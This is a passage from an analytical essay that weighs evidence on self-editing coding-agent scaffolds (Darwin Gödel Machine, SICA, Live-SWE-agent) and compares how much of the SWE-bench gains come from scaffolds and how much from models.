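- **Time.** SICA had five minutes per problem, and Zhang and colleagues also set a time limit. Anthropic describes no time limit.
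- **Attempts.** The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent writes up to three solutions and picks one, while Anthropic describes a single continuous run. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet made parallel attempts and a ranking step chose among them, its score rose to 70.3%, which may be a fairer comparison for an agent that tries three times.
- **Models.** SICA also had a helper agent that ran on o3-mini.

SICA's result looks better given that it reached about the same score under a tighter time limit, while the extra attempts make the Darwin Gödel Machine's result look worse. People had also built better agents than the simple ones. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) reports that at the end of December 2024, the open-source agent OpenHands ranked third on the benchmark's leaderboard with this model, and Anthropic's agent ranked ninth.

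### What the agents found without help

Both systems added a good edit tool without being told that their seeds lacked one, so it would be unfair to dismiss the recovered points as an artefact of the setup. This ability would be useful to someone who has a poor agent and doesn't know why it fails.

Anthropic's agent is also less simple than its small number of tools suggests. The company optimised the scaffold for this version of Claude and put "a lot of effort" into the tool descriptions, testing how a model might misunderstand them and rewriting them to prevent it. The edit tool, for example, requires absolute file paths because models sometimes lost track of which folder they were in. Matching this agent from a poor start, without copying it, is therefore an achievement.

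Zhang and colleagues also compared their agent with the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. They scored both on the same subset of tasks and found them comparable. They acknowledge that their agent fell short of the best closed-source ones.

The paper's best evidence that the gain didn't come only from a weak starting agent is its result on the Polyglot benchmark. The starting agent scored below Aider and the evolved agent scored far above it, even though Aider's developers had tested it against Polyglot for over a year. An agent that evolved only on Python tasks also beat Aider in the other languages, so the lead doesn't come from memorising particular tasks.

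The comparison still favors the evolved agent more than it appears to. It counts only first attempts, although Aider's leaderboard allows two. Aider also has to work with many models and with people, while the search only had to raise o3-mini's score. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved Polyglot agent scored about the same as its starting agent. The search seems to have found a good scaffold for one model that Aider worked poorly with, which is a real but narrow advance over the human-made agent.

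### Live-SWE-agent and a better starting point

If much of the gain came from a weak starting agent, an agent that starts out strong should gain less from editing itself. Xia and colleagues' Live-SWE-agent starts from mini-SWE-agent. Live-SWE-agent's initial prompt explains how to write a tool as a script, and a message after every step prompts the agent to consider whether a new tool would help. The agent can write, run and revise tools while it works on the problem, but its main loop stays the same.

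Some of its tools are general, such as an editor that warns when it can't find the text to replace. Others suit a single problem. For a bug in a library catalogue, the agent wrote a program that displays MARC files, a format for publication records, so it could read the binary test cases. Xia and colleagues argue that nobody could have known at the start that the problem needed such a tool.

They tested it with four models on all 500 tasks:

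| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 |

Each gain is between one and two standard errors if the scores are independent. The gains average about 3.7 points, or 2.5 standard errors, so some benefit is likely. The cost per problem changed little, from a cent less with GPT-5 to 12 cents more with Claude. But Xia and colleagues took the mini-SWE-agent scores from published results instead of rerunning the agent, so other differences between the runs may have contributed to the gains.

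The paper concludes that stronger models benefit more. The gains in its table show no clear trend when measured in percentage points. As a share of the problems each model previously failed, they are 8% for GPT-5 mini, 16% for Claude and 12% for Gemini, which gives the claim some support. OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct fixes, which also makes further gains harder for models that already score high.

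On the 60 tasks that Wang and colleagues used to compare offline searches, Live-SWE-agent scored 65.0%, compared with 50.0% for their version of SICA and 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Xia and colleagues present this as an advantage of self-editing during the task. Part of the lead probably existed before any editing, because Live-SWE-agent started from a stronger agent, mini-SWE-agent. With GPT-5 mini on the full benchmark, mini-SWE-agent scores 6.6 points higher than the agent that Wang and colleagues' searches started from.

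Live-SWE-agent avoids the $22,000 search, but it builds its tools from scratch for each problem. It doesn't carry a useful editor from one task to the next, so its gains can't accumulate.

### Whether strong models still need the help

Several studies from 2026 examined which models gain from automatic scaffold editing, and most found smaller gains for stronger models. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a scaffold evolved with one model added 5.1 to 10.1 points when used with models from three other families, and the models with the most room to improve gained the most. Good edits also added less together than the sum of their separate gains. For example, two edits worth 4 points each on their own might add only 5 together, because they prevent some of the same failures.

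Very weak models don't benefit much from an evolved scaffold. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B loaded the scaffold in only 25% of cases, compared with about 96% for strong models, and followed its instructions less and less as a task went on. Mid-range models such as GPT-OSS-120B gained the most. Claude Opus 4.6 was already near the ceiling and gained less.

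*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) ran the same editing procedure with three models in eight programming languages. Most of the resulting scaffolds beat both a minimal seed and mini-SWE-agent on held-out tasks. Based on what the scaffolds contained, the paper attributes the gains to compensating for execution mistakes that the agent could recover from. Where such mistakes were rare, the gain was close to zero. This explanation also fits SICA's early rise, since wasting five minutes rewriting a file is a mistake of this kind.

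A frontier model with a mature scaffold may have few such mistakes left. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), models including GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote their own scaffolds with no restriction on what they could edit. The confidence intervals for several differences between these scaffolds and production ones included zero, which is consistent with no advantage, though some of the test sets were too small to rule out a modest one. Matching a production scaffold automatically could still save people a lot of work. Further editing on a new domain did improve GPT-5.6 Sol's results on that domain's multimodal tasks.

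The gains may be small partly because developers now train models inside coding agents. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that this training adapts the model to agent work once, in advance, so a custom scaffold adds less. The evidence comes mainly from two releases of DeepSeek V4 on comparable base models, and the paper calls it suggestive.

A software vendor's own test supports the same conclusion. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes removing all the advanced tools from the company's coding agent, leaving only a shell and tools for reading, writing and editing files. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score changed very little. The result is credible because Verdent sells the advanced tools and has no commercial reason to understate their value. The company's explanation is that the benchmark is too simple to need them.

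Scaffold editing produced large gains on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 4.8, so a strong model can still benefit when the task calls for tools that a standard scaffold lacks. SWE-bench Verified is a poor place to look for such gains, although both self-editing coding agents got their headline results there.

### Scaffold gains and model gains

Epoch AI concludes that the scaffold determines a SWE-bench score as much as the model's raw capability does. This is easy to believe after comparing the Darwin Gödel Machine's seed with Anthropic's agent, but the size of the effect depends on the starting point:

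| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold: the Darwin Gödel Machine's seed to its best agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Scaffold: mini-SWE-agent to Live-SWE-agent | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Scaffold: one attempt to ranked parallel attempts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.3% |
| Model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June to October 2024 version | Anthropic's agent | 33.4% | 49.0% |
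| Model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's agent, with one added tool | 49% | 62.3% |
| Model: GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 65.0% | 74.2% |

Apart from the first row, the scaffold changes gained 5 to 7 points and the model changes gained 9 to 16. The tool added in the fifth row gives the model a place to write down its thoughts between actions. It can't explain much of that row's gain, because Anthropic measured its separate effect as an average improvement of 1.6%. The new model cost users the same per token as the old one, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, though developing it presumably cost far more than any of these searches.

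The gains from a better model and a better scaffold also depend on each other. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Zhang and colleagues' evolved agent gained 9.5 points, but their seed agent gained nothing, because its tools were so poor that it could barely benefit from the better model. Once an agent has adequate tools, the model becomes the main limit, and further scaffold edits help less.

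The weak starting agent limits what we can conclude about sustained returns from the Darwin Gödel Machine's control experiment. If Anthropic's 49% is a fair guide to the model's ability on these tasks, both the fixed and the changing improver were mostly recovering performance the model was already known to reach. The changing one recovered more of it, so self-editing still helped. But an agent can gain a missing edit tool only once, and the run ended at about the point where the agent would have needed to find other kinds of improvement.

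A better improver may also matter less than the idea of recursion suggests. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* kept the task-solving agent the same and varied the model that edited its scaffold. Weak and strong editors produced similar gains. If a much stronger editor makes little difference, giving the same model better editing tools may not help much either. The transferred meta agents in *Hyperagents* are evidence against this, since they produced far better graders than the original meta agent did, but they too started from an agent with an obvious fault.

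A new model could allow scaffold edits to produce some further gains, because it makes different mistakes and may be able to use tools that its predecessor couldn't. *Agentic Harness Engineering* notes that a scaffold tuned for one model often does worse with another and needs adapting again. Self-editing could then keep producing gains as long as new models arrive, but the progress would come from the people who train those models.

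Starting the Darwin Gödel Machine's search from Anthropic's two-tool agent would be a harder test. The search could not gain by adding a missing edit tool, so if it still outperformed a version with a fixed improver, that would be much better evidence that improving the improver continues to produce gains.
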